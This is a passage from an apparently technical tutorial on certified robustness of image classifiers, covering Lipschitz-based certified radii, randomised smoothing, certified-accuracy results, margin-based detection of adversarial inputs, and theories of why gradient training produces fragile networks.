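Suppose the list of a network's scores has an l2 Lipschitz constant of L. A perturbation δ then changes the scores by at most L‖δ‖₂, measured as the l2 norm of the list of changes. By the flip implication, a flip needs a change of at least γ(x)/√2, where γ(x) is the score margin. The label therefore stays the same for every perturbation with

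‖δ‖₂ < γ(x) / (√2 L).

The √2 comes from the smallest change to the scores that produces a tie. If the winner leads by γ, this change lowers the winner's score by γ/2 and raises the runner-up's by γ/2. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, prove the guarantee by calculating the l2 norm of this change, γ/√2. Lowering the winner's score alone would take a change of γ.

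Other norms need a different constant. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2024) gives the general factor as 2^((p−1)/p) when both the perturbation and the score changes are measured in the l_p norm. The factor is 1 for l1 and 2 for l-infinity, where the top score can fall and the second-highest score can rise by the full amount at the same time. A two-class classifier with a single score f(x) has no second score to change, so its radius is |f(x)|/L.

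For linear scores, L is the *largest singular value* of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In the earlier example with classes A, B and C, L is 4.38 and the score margin at (1, 1) is 0.2. The certified radius is 0.2 / (1.414 × 4.38) = 0.032. This guarantee is correct, but the true input margin is 0.2, about six times larger. The certified radius is so much smaller because the formula divides the small lead over B by a steepness that comes mostly from other score differences.

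### AlexNet's layer bounds

The simplest bound on a deep network's L is the product of its layers' bounds. If one layer stretches a change by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch it by at most 6. Replacing negative numbers with zero never enlarges a change, so each layer's bound is the largest singular value of its weight matrix.

Szegedy and colleagues calculated these bounds for AlexNet's eight weight layers as 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 793,000, so a score margin of 10 certifies an l2 radius of 10 / (1.414 × 793,000), or about 0.000009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by a single brightness level is a change about 440 times the certified radius.

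Even this bound is optimistic, because Szegedy and colleagues assumed that max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, never enlarges a change. Avant and Morgansen prove that it can when the windows overlap, since one input value may be the maximum of several windows. With windows of 3 by 3 values that move two places at a time, pooling can at most double the size of a change. AlexNet has three such layers, so a strict bound could be up to eight times larger.

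A large bound does not prove that a flip exists, as Szegedy and colleagues point out. Multiplying the layers' constants gives the worst case, in which the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first feature by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1.

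The attacks on AlexNet do produce flips, but at much larger distances. The average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues found corresponds to an l2 norm of about 2.5 on a 224-by-224 colour photograph. Between 0.000009 and 2.5, the crude bound gives no information. Later methods still give large Lipschitz bounds for ordinary designs. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) lists bounds from about 52,500 to 196,000 for an 18-layer ImageNet network.

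### Bounds near one input

A certificate for one photograph only needs a bound that holds near that photograph. Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko used such a local bound in 2017. For each competitor k, their method finds the largest dual norm of the gradient of z_t − z_k within distance R of the input, then divides the winner's lead over k by it. The smallest of these ratios is a certified radius if it does not exceed R. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 tutorial on certified networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues, connects this result to the simpler one with a single L.

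In the linear example, treating each competitor separately makes the certified radius equal to the true input margin, because the ratios are then the two distances calculated earlier, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. In a deep network, the hard part is finding the largest gradient. Sampling points near the input can miss it, and a certificate based on an underestimate is invalid.

Avant and Morgansen calculate a safe local bound layer by layer. Their program takes an image and a perturbation limit and computes the highest input each ReLU could receive. If that input is below zero for every permitted perturbation, the ReLU always outputs zero, and the program leaves it out of the calculation for later layers. The local bound grows with the perturbation limit, so the program raises the limit until the guarantee no longer holds.

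For one MNIST digit, this increased the certified l2 radius from 0.00051 to 0.052. For one CIFAR-10 image, the radius rose from 0.00039 to 0.0042. The smallest perturbation the attacks found that changed this image's label was 2.6, about 600 times larger than the certified radius, so the true margin could be anywhere between 0.0042 and 2.6.

Calculating the margin exactly would close the gap, but it is intractable in general. Once we fix which ReLUs are on or off, the scores are linear and the nearest boundary point is easy to find. But 100 ReLUs that could each be on or off allow up to 2^100 combinations, about 10^30. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Knowing the exact margin would settle the verification question for any perturbation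 limit, so finding the margin is at least as hard.

For small networks, programs can determine exactly whether a perturbation can flip the label. For larger ones, Brau and colleagues describe verifiers that replace the set of reachable scores with a simpler set that contains it. If the same class scores highest everywhere in the larger set, the label cannot flip. Otherwise, the verifier returns "unknown", because the network may never produce the scores that would change the label.

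### Training for a larger radius

If an image lies close to the decision boundary, no calculation can certify a large radius around it. Training has to move the boundary farther away by increasing the score margin divided by the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying every score by 10 doesn't increase the certified radius, because it multiplies both the margin and L by 10.

Yusuke Tsuzuku, Issei Sato and Masashi Sugiyama built this ratio into training in 2018. Their method subtracts √2 Lε from the true class's score before calculating the cross-entropy, so the loss is low only if the true class's lead is well over what a certificate at radius ε requires. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the method subtracts 0.707. If the true class scores 2.0 and the only other class scores 1.6, this turns a lead of 0.4 into a deficit of 0.307 and raises the loss from 0.51 to 0.86. The worst-case loss for a linear classifier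 has the same form, with the dual norm of the weights in place of the Lipschitz constant.

Another approach is to design the network so that L = 1. Each layer then has a largest singular value of at most 1, often because its weight matrix is *orthogonal*, meaning it rotates or reflects its input without changing lengths. The product of the layer bounds is then 1, and one run of the network gives a certified radius of γ/√2.

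Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary 56-layer one on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network has a score margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 0.07 flips its label. The other network has a score margin of only 0.34, but this is enough to guarantee that no perturbation with an l2 norm below about 0.24 can flip its label.

Fixing L = 1 still allows any decision boundary. With two classes, the score can be the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an input by some amount changes this score by at most the same amount, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 whatever the boundary's shape. Its absolute value is exactly the input margin. The difficulty is training a network to find such a score while keeping the boundary in a useful place.

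The designer also has to give up some standard components. The attention layers in transformers multiply functions of the input together, so unmodified ones have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid both attention and convolution. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image by some number of pixels, with or without reversing the sign of its values. Their network therefore mixes information between positions by shifting some of its internal values sideways, up or down, and uses orthogonal matrices for the rest.

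### Randomised smoothing

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter found a radius that can be calculated without knowing the network's Lipschitz constant. Their method, *randomised smoothing*, uses the vote over noisy copies described earlier, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The vote shares vary smoothly with the input even if the network's own scores change very steeply.

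To see how steeply a vote share can fall, suppose the network votes for class A on 90 percent of the noisy copies and the boundary is flat. On a bell curve, 90 percent of the area lies below 1.28 standard deviations, so the boundary is 1.28σ from the input. Moving the input by r towards the boundary leaves it 1.28 − r/σ standard deviations away. The position on the bell curve that corresponds to a vote share p, written Φ⁻¹(p), therefore falls by exactly 1/σ for each unit the input moves towards the boundary.

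A flat boundary is the worst case. Among all regions that capture 90 percent of the noise, the region behind a flat boundary loses votes fastest as the input moves. The new score of every class therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever network casts the votes. In the worst case, the winner's score falls at that rate while the runner-up's rises at the same rate, so the lead shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit. The factor is 2 instead of √2 because the limit applies to each score separately. The certified l2 radius is

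(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the top two vote shares.

With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the converted scores are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If the boundary is flat, a perturbation of that size can reduce the winner's share to exactly one half, so no larger radius would be correct for every network with these votes. Raising the shares to 0.99 and 0.01 extends the radius to 1.16. Doubling σ would double the radius if the shares stayed the same, but more noise usually makes the votes less decisive.

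An operator can only estimate the exact shares from a sample, and the sample size limits the radius. If every vote goes to the same class and the operator accepts a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate, the largest radius that can be certified with σ = 0.5 is 1.23 for 1,000 copies and 1.91 for 100,000. Hu and colleagues object that even this small chance of error is too high where security requires an absolute guarantee. They add that most tests of smoothing have been limited to 1,000 images or fewer because each image requires thousands of runs.

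### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and whose labels are certified at a stated radius. Accuracy under the worst permitted perturbations is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy measured under attack.

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a 2025 network that also has L = 1, using figures that Hu and colleagues report for both. All radii are l2 distances, and 36/255 is about 0.14.

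| Images | Radius | BRONet, clean | BRONet, certified | LipNeXt, clean | LipNeXt, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 87.2% | 67.4% | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 87.2% | 54.5% | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | not reported | not reported | 41.0% | 22.4% |

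LipNeXt's lead is 5.5 points on clean CIFAR-10 images but only 1.3 points at the largest certified radius. On ImageNet, LipNeXt has 2 billion parameters and BRONet has 86 million. BRONet's certified accuracy was 40.7 percent with additional AI-generated training images and 37.6 percent without them. More data generally helps Lipschitz networks. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percent to certified accuracy.

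Smoothing still does much better at large radii on ImageNet. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues certified 71 percent accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that beats all earlier ones on ImageNet except those that use diffusion models, and runs 9 to 12 times faster than the best diffusion-based method.

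These guarantees also depend on correct software. Brau and colleagues describe exploitable errors discovered in an audit of one published certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified a model on 98.42 percent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks produced adversarial examples within that distance. A more general risk comes from the *power method*, a common way to estimate a largest singular value. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early can make L too small and the certified radius too large. LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic could cause a similar problem, since rounding can leave its matrices not quite orthogonal.

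### Detecting perturbed inputs

The Lipschitz argument also limits how confident a network can be after a small perturbation has flipped its label. Suppose the perturbation has an l2 norm of at most ε and changes the label from t to k. Class t led k by at least γ(x) before the change, and k leads t by at least γ(x + δ) afterwards. The difference between their scores has therefore moved by at least the sum of the two margins. It can move by at most √2 Lε, so

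γ(x + δ) ≤ √2 Lε − γ(x).

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) base a detector on this inequality in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. The operator doesn't know the original image, but that image's margin cannot be negative. Rejecting every input with a score margin below √2 Lε therefore catches every successful attack within the limit, but it also rejects clean images with small margins.

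Zhang and colleagues tested the rule, which rejects an image when its margin γ is below √2 Lε, on CIFAR-10 images using SortNet, a network with L = 1. At ε = 0.1, the rule detected every successful attack and rejected 10.5 percent of clean images. It rejected 31.5 percent of clean images at ε = 0.3, 58.5 percent at 0.5 and 95 percent at 1. They report that rejecting images by SortNet's own certified radius gives many more false alarms, 86 percent at ε = 0.5. But the margin is below √2 Lε exactly when the certified radius γ/(√2 L) is below ε. The two rules are therefore the same if they use the same constants, so the inequality cannot explain the improvement.

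The rule is useless for ordinary networks when L is a crude bound. With AlexNet's bound, it would reject every image with a score margin below 112,000 at ε = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues estimate a local constant by attacking each incoming image and measuring how fast its score margin falls. One of their detectors also moves the image towards a nearby point with a larger margin and includes that point in the estimate. On an ImageNet transformer at ε = 0.1, this detector caught every successful attack in the test and rejected 3.6 percent of clean images. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it rejected 29.9 percent of clean images at ε = 0.1 and 93.6 percent at ε = 0.5.

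The estimate may be too small, so detection is no longer guaranteed for every attack. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is guaranteed when the estimate reaches a certain threshold, and 63 percent of the successful attacks on the transformer met this condition. The threshold depends on the unperturbed image, so an experimenter can check the condition but an operator who receives only the perturbed image cannot. When attackers designed their perturbations to produce a large margin for the wrong class, only 3 to 33 percent of successful attacks met the condition. A slower estimate based on several attacks raised this to at least 67.5 percent. Few of these attacks escaped detection in practice, at most 2.8 percent of attempts on ImageNet.

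### Norms, accuracy and correct labels

A certified radius applies to one norm. An l2 radius of r guarantees an l-infinity radius of only r/√d, because changing all d features by that amount gives an l2 norm of r. LipNeXt's radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore covers changes of up to about 0.65 brightness levels to every feature, while attack tests commonly allow 8. The certified percentages above and the accuracies under l-infinity attack in the previous section measure different things.

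Smoothing with Gaussian noise has the same weakness, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes the l-infinity radii it certifies as inherently small. Networks designed for that norm do better. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), Lipschitz-based methods have the best certified results on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity limit of 8/255. Neither kind of certificate covers a rotation or a change in lighting that moves the image beyond the radius.

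Certification also lowers accuracy. The classifier in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), a smoothing method for ImageNet, labels 88.6 percent of clean photographs correctly before smoothing. LipNeXt labels 57.0 percent correctly when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0 percent when trained for a radius of 1. Differences in training data and design account for part of the gap between LipNeXt and the first classifier. The drop from 57.0 to 41.0 percent is better evidence of a trade-off, since the two LipNeXt networks have the same design and differ mainly in the radius they were trained for.

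A certificate's most basic limitation is that it guarantees a constant label, even if that label is wrong. If a network classifies a pig as an airliner, a certified radius proves that it will classify every altered copy within that radius the same way. Certified accuracy excludes these errors because the correct labels of the test images are known, but an operator who runs the network on new images doesn't have correct labels to check against.

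Some small changes ought to alter the label. Adding a stroke of ten fully inked pixels can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7, a change with an l2 norm of √10, or about 3.2. A change of the same norm spread evenly over all 784 pixels would alter each one by only 0.11 and leave the digit easy to read. A network certified to keep the label 1 for every image within a radius of 4 must misread the 7, because the 7 lies inside that radius.

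In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues altered images within a radius where a real network provably kept its label, and human labellers assigned the altered images to a different class. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks worse at recognising these changes.

Certified regions with different labels cannot overlap, so the distance between two images limits how large their radii can be. If a network labels both the 1 and the 7 correctly, their certified l2 radii can add up to at most 3.2. In the l-infinity norm, one limit applies to every pair of images. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so a perturbation of 0.5 can turn any image into the same grey rectangle. No classifier can therefore certify a radius of 0.5 for two images that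 it labels differently.

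## Why training leaves inputs close to the boundary

In standard image collections, images with different labels are far enough apart to allow much larger input margins than ordinary networks have. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four collections for the closest images with different labels, measuring distance in the l-infinity norm. The collections included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "fish".

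| Images | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The comparison sets aside a handful of very noisy images and duplicates in the last two collections.

Two images with different labels can both have a margin of ε only if they are at least 2ε apart. All four datasets meet this condition, SVHN by a factor of 1.5 and Restricted ImageNet by a factor of 18. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between training images with different labels is 0.106, or about 27 brightness levels, yet changes of 8 levels can reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero.

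### What separation implies

Yang and colleagues prove that if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every input correctly and gives each one a margin of at least r. With two classes, its score is

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / 2r.

A positive input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the other class, so it scores at least 1. A move shorter than r changes each distance by less than r, so it lowers the score by less than 1 and can't flip the label.

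Building this classifier requires knowing every input that could belong to each class. With only a training set, the same formula labels a new image by its nearest training image, which can easily belong to the wrong class. Classes can be separated even when their labels are meaningless. If 50,000 images of CIFAR-10's size had random pixels and labels chosen by coin toss, every pair would almost certainly be more than 0.9 apart, but no classifier could predict the label of the next image.

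Experiments in the same paper suggest that robustness is harder to achieve on new images than on training images. Under attack, a network that Yang and colleagues trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 correctly classified about 93 percent of its training images but only 43.5 percent of test images. With a related training method, adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, raised accuracy under attack from 48.6 to 52.3 percent. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

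Yang and colleagues infer that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict. Their measurements show that the distances between these images don't force a conflict, but they don't show how many training images it would take to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

### What gradient descent maximises

Ordinary training has no explicit term for input margins, but it still enlarges a margin of some kind. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) identified this margin for linear scores without a constant term. They assumed that some choice of weights labels every training example correctly, and that gradient descent minimises the logistic loss or a similar one.

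Once the classifier labels every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the weights larger. An example with signed score s then has a loss of about e^(−s), so an example with a score of 5 affects the weights about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10. The examples with the lowest scores eventually determine the direction of the weights. Soudry and colleagues prove that this direction approaches the one with the largest l2 margin, meaning the largest possible distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

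After t training steps, the loss is proportional to 1/t, but the gap between the margin and its maximum generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving that gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

The classifier with the largest l2 margin does not always have the largest l-infinity margin. With two training examples, (2, 1) labelled +1 and (−2, −1) labelled −1, gradient descent approaches weights proportional to (2, 1), which give an l2 margin of √5 (about 2.24) and an l-infinity margin of 5/3 (about 1.67). The weights (1, 0) have a smaller l2 margin, 2, but their l-infinity margin is also 2, the most any classifier can achieve on these examples.

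With more features the difference can be much larger. Suppose each positive example has a first feature of 1 and a hundred others of 0.1 each, and each negative example has the negatives of these values. Gradient descent uses all the features, because the hundred weak ones together add as much to the squared l2 margin as the first one does. The resulting classifier has an l2 margin of 1.41 and an l-infinity margin of 2/11, or 0.18. A classifier that ignored the weak features would have a margin of 1 in both norms.

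The outcome also depends on the training algorithm. Soudry and colleagues point out that with small enough steps, coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, approaches the largest l-infinity margin (which they call the "L1 margin", after the norm of the weights). Adaptive methods such as Adam, a variant of gradient descent, lead to other solutions. If the model also learns a constant term, gradient descent treats it as another weight to keep small, so the margin it approaches is not quite the largest l2 margin.

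### Margins relative to the weights

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the score by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without constant terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. The counterpart of the margin in these networks is the *normalised margin*, which is the smallest signed score on the training set divided by the L-th power of the weights' l2 norm. Unlike the earlier margin, it is not a distance in the input.

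Lyu and Li prove that once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. The weights approach the direction of a *KKT point*, a set of weights that meets the first-order conditions for being the smallest that gives every training example a signed score of at least 1. A KKT point may not be the smallest such set.

For fully connected ReLU networks, the normalised margin is a lower bound on the l2 input margin of every training example, so raising it by training longer might improve robustness. On MNIST, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the step size as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012, with a training loss below 10^(−800). Lyu and Li report a noticeable gain in l2 robustness on training and test images. But the input margin can stay far below what is possible even when its lower bound rises.

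### When the smallest weights are the fragile ones

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example in which smaller weights mean much smaller input margins. With 100 features, it has 100 training examples, each equal to 10 in one feature and 0 in all the others. Half are positive and half negative. Consider two networks with one hidden neuron per example, both of which add the outputs of the positive examples' neurons and subtract those of the negative ones:

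- In network A, neuron j outputs max(0, 0.2x_j − 1).
- In network B, neuron j outputs max(0, 0.1x_j).

Networks A and B both give every training example a signed score of 1. In A, a neuron stays off until its feature exceeds 5, so no perturbation with an l2 norm below 5 can flip any label. In B, every neuron is on the verge of switching on. Raising the 50 features of the opposite class by 0.4 each lowers the signed score by 50 × 0.04 = 2, from 1 to −1. This perturbation has an l2 norm of only 2.83, and the smallest one that brings the score to zero has a norm of about 1.4.

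B nevertheless has the larger normalised margin, because its squared weights, including the constants and the output weights of ±1, sum to 101, compared with 204 for A. The constants of −1 that keep A's neurons off add to A's sum and so reduce its normalised margin. The contrast grows with more features, since A's guarantee increases as √d/2 while B's margin stays near 1.4.

The theorem covers more general data. It concerns two-layer ReLU networks of any width and *gradient flow*, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Its other premises are as follows:

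- There are m training examples, each with an l2 norm of √d.
- The examples are nearly at right angles to each other. If p is the largest absolute inner product between any two, m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).
- Each label belongs to at least a fixed share of the examples.
- At some time, training reaches a loss low enough to guarantee that every training label is correct.

For such data, Vardi and colleagues construct a network that labels every example correctly and that only perturbations of order √d can fool. This is the best order possible, because the examples themselves are at most 2√d apart. They then prove that gradient flow ends at a network that a perturbation of order √(d/m) defeats. The proof runs roughly like this:

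1. By Lyu and Li's result and later work on the same question, training approaches a KKT point. At every KKT point for these data, each training example has a signed score of exactly 1.
2. Each neuron's weights are a sum of training examples. Neurons that raise the score add positive examples and subtract negative ones, and neurons that lower the score do the reverse.
3. Let z be a small multiple of the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. Subtracting z from a positive example lowers the input to every score-raising neuron and raises the input to every score-lowering one. Because the examples are nearly at right angles, cross terms can't cancel this effect.
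4. If z is just large enough to switch on the score-lowering neurons and push them further, the score drops from 1 to −1 or below.

Adding z to a negative example flips it in the same way, so one pattern works against every training example. The pattern depends only on the data, so it also works against any other two-layer network that gradient flow might reach. This would explain universal perturbations and why perturbations transfer between networks, at least in this setting. If the examples are exactly at right angles to each other and m is proportional to d, the l2 norm of z doesn't grow with d.

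Real image collections come nowhere near meeting these premises. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images that resemble each other, each with 3,072 features. With that many features, the theorem would cover at most 1,024 images, even if they were all at right angles. Vardi and colleagues tested larger sets of random inputs, with up to d^1.5 examples. One small pattern still flipped the label of every example whose score was within 10 percent of the lowest, and these examples made up at least 92 percent of the training set. Widening the hidden layer from 100 to 8,000 neurons hardly changed the size of the pattern. However, they trained these networks until the loss fell below 10^(−30), much further than engineers usually go.

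### New inputs and slow improvement

Frei, Vardi and colleagues extend the result from training examples to new ones in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023). Their data form k clusters, each with one label, and the cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. The training set can be much larger than d if it has enough examples from each cluster. They prove that gradient flow then ends at a network that labels almost all new inputs correctly, but that a single perturbation pattern of order √(d/k) flips the labels of almost all of them. Again, there is a two-layer network that is both accurate and robust to perturbations of up to √d/8.

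A linear classifier shows where the √(d/k) comes from. Suppose there are d = 1,000,000 features and k = 10,000 very tight clusters with centres exactly at right angles. The classifier's weights are the sum of the centres, with a minus sign for negative clusters, divided by d. These weights have an l2 norm of 0.1, and every centre has a signed score of 1, so its input margin is 1/0.1 = 10, which equals √(d/k). The robust network has an input margin of at least 125, because near any one input it responds only to the direction of that input's own cluster. Frei and colleagues show that the trained network, although nonlinear, stays sensitive to all k directions, much like the linear classifier.

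A different activation function can change the outcome. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 proof by Hancheng Min and René Vidal that gradient flow finds robust networks on clustered data if the neurons apply a polynomial version of ReLU. Training also does not always find the largest normalised margin. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, prove that adding three examples to any linearly separable dataset can lead gradient flow to a linear classifier even though a nonlinear one would have a larger normalised margin.

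Even where training does head for the best input margin, it may take a very long time. Smorodinsky and colleagues study a network with one input feature, two ReLU neurons and two training examples, at −1 and 1. The best boundary is at 0, which gives both examples a margin of 1. Write w_1 and b_1 for the first neuron's weight and constant, and w_2 and b_2 for the second's. Late in training, the boundary is at

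(b_2 − b_1) / (w_1 − w_2).

The numerator of this fraction settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like the logarithm of the number of steps t. For almost all starting weights, the gap to the best margin therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. In about 10 percent of successful runs, the constant is at least 1. The denominator must then reach at least 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of the best position, which takes roughly 10^43 steps or more. A common way of setting the starting weights makes all the constants zero, which puts the boundary at exactly 0. Training then moves the boundary away before slowly bringing it back.

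Slow convergence alone can't explain why image networks are fragile. With a constant of 1 and a step size of 0.05, the boundary in this example would be about 0.09 from the best position after a million steps, and the smaller margin would still be about 0.91. The margins of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fall much further short of the largest margins possible given the distances between images.

### Features that predict well but break easily

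*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looks for the cause in the data instead. It defines a feature as any number computed from the image, such as a single pixel value or a measure of how furry the image looks. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the correct label, and a useful feature is *non-robust* if a permitted perturbation can remove or reverse that correlation. In the example with a hundred weak pixel values, their average is a useful non-robust feature because it predicts the label perfectly, but changing each value by slightly more than 0.1 reverses the prediction.

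Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a classifier will use such features if they help. To test whether real images contain them, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a target class, and perturbed the image by an l2 norm of at most 0.5 until an ordinary network chose that class. They then relabelled it with the target class. To a person, almost every image in the new training set looks mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

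| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed target for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10 percent. In the last row, the visible content of the images is misleading. If every dog is labelled as the next class on the list, a network that learned to recognise dogs would give every real dog the wrong label. The network can only have reached 43.7 percent by learning something from the perturbations that also holds for clean images.

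In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images but kept ordinary training. To replace each image, they started from a randomly chosen one and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the original. Ordinary training on the new images gave 85.4 percent accuracy on clean test images and 48.2 percent under attack at an l2 limit of 0.25, compared with 95.3 percent and 4.5 percent for ordinary training on the original images. When they used an ordinary network to make the new images, accuracy under attack was 0.8 percent. Changing only the training images can therefore make a classifier somewhat more robust, though here they used an adversarially trained network to make those images.

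The account also predicts that perturbations made for one network should fool others, since networks trained on similar data should find similar non-robust features. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also the easiest to fool with perturbations made for the original network.

### Replies and later work

In a 2019 reply to Ilyas and colleagues in the journal *Distill*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and found that training on them doesn't produce a good classifier. Some perturbations therefore exploit quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say their experiments show that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, without ruling out other causes.

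Gabriel Goh checked whether the perturbations had also slightly altered robust features, which would let the new network learn the target classes in an unintended way. This leak accounted for a small amount of the accuracy in the set with random targets. It is unlikely to explain the 43.7 percent, because the robust features in the set behind that figure mostly indicate the wrong class. Goh also noted that the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature would include a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues answer that networks trained only on such mixtures would not have generalised to clean images.

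*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, agrees that these features are not just overfitting, because they help to predict labels in new data. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, the labels computers had given to most of the adversarial images they saw. At least some of these patterns may therefore be more recognizable to people than the word "imperceptible" suggests.

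*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a more recent rival explanation. *Superposition* means a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and can interfere with one another. This kind of explanation would attribute the weakness to how a network stores what it learns rather than to the images. It would still have to account for the relabelling experiment, because interference peculiar to one network wouldn't teach a second network to recognise clean images unless networks trained on the same data tend to overlap their features in similar ways.

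### Is the network too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this fragility to the near-linearity of networks with many inputs. The newer results conflict with that explanation if it means such networks are bound to be fragile. Vardi and colleagues' robust network is made of ReLU neurons, as is the fragile one that training finds. Ilyas and colleagues made a network more robust by changing only its training images. They also object that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust, and that some adversarial examples lie where the linear prediction fails.

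In other respects, the accounts describe the same facts at different levels. Near-linearity explains why following the gradient flips the label. The training results and the features account offer possible explanations for why the gradient is so large in directions where the classes barely differ. Ilyas and colleagues' mathematical model is itself linear. It has two classes with bell-shaped distributions around opposite means, and the most accurate classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance.

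Suppose the positive class has mean (1, 0.1), the negative class has mean (−1, −0.1), and the two features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The most accurate weights are then (1, 40). This classifier is 98.7 percent accurate, but an input at the positive mean has an l2 margin of only 0.125. Using the first feature alone raises that margin to 1 but lowers accuracy to 84.1 percent, so the higher accuracy depends on the fragile second feature. Yang and colleagues object that the classes in a similar model overlap, unlike those in the image collections they measured. Ilyas and colleagues agree that in some closely related settings a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, and only robust training finds it.

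The pattern in Frei and colleagues' theorem is a useful non-robust feature, because it points from the negative clusters towards the positive ones and predicts the labels of new inputs. In Vardi and colleagues' experiments, the labels were random, so nothing in the inputs could predict a new label, yet one small pattern still flipped nearly all the training examples. Training can therefore produce fragile networks even when the data contain no useful features. In the relabelling experiment on real images, however, the perturbations carried information that holds beyond the training set, so overfitting of the kind that Tanay and Griffin described as boundary tilting can't be the whole cause of fragility there.
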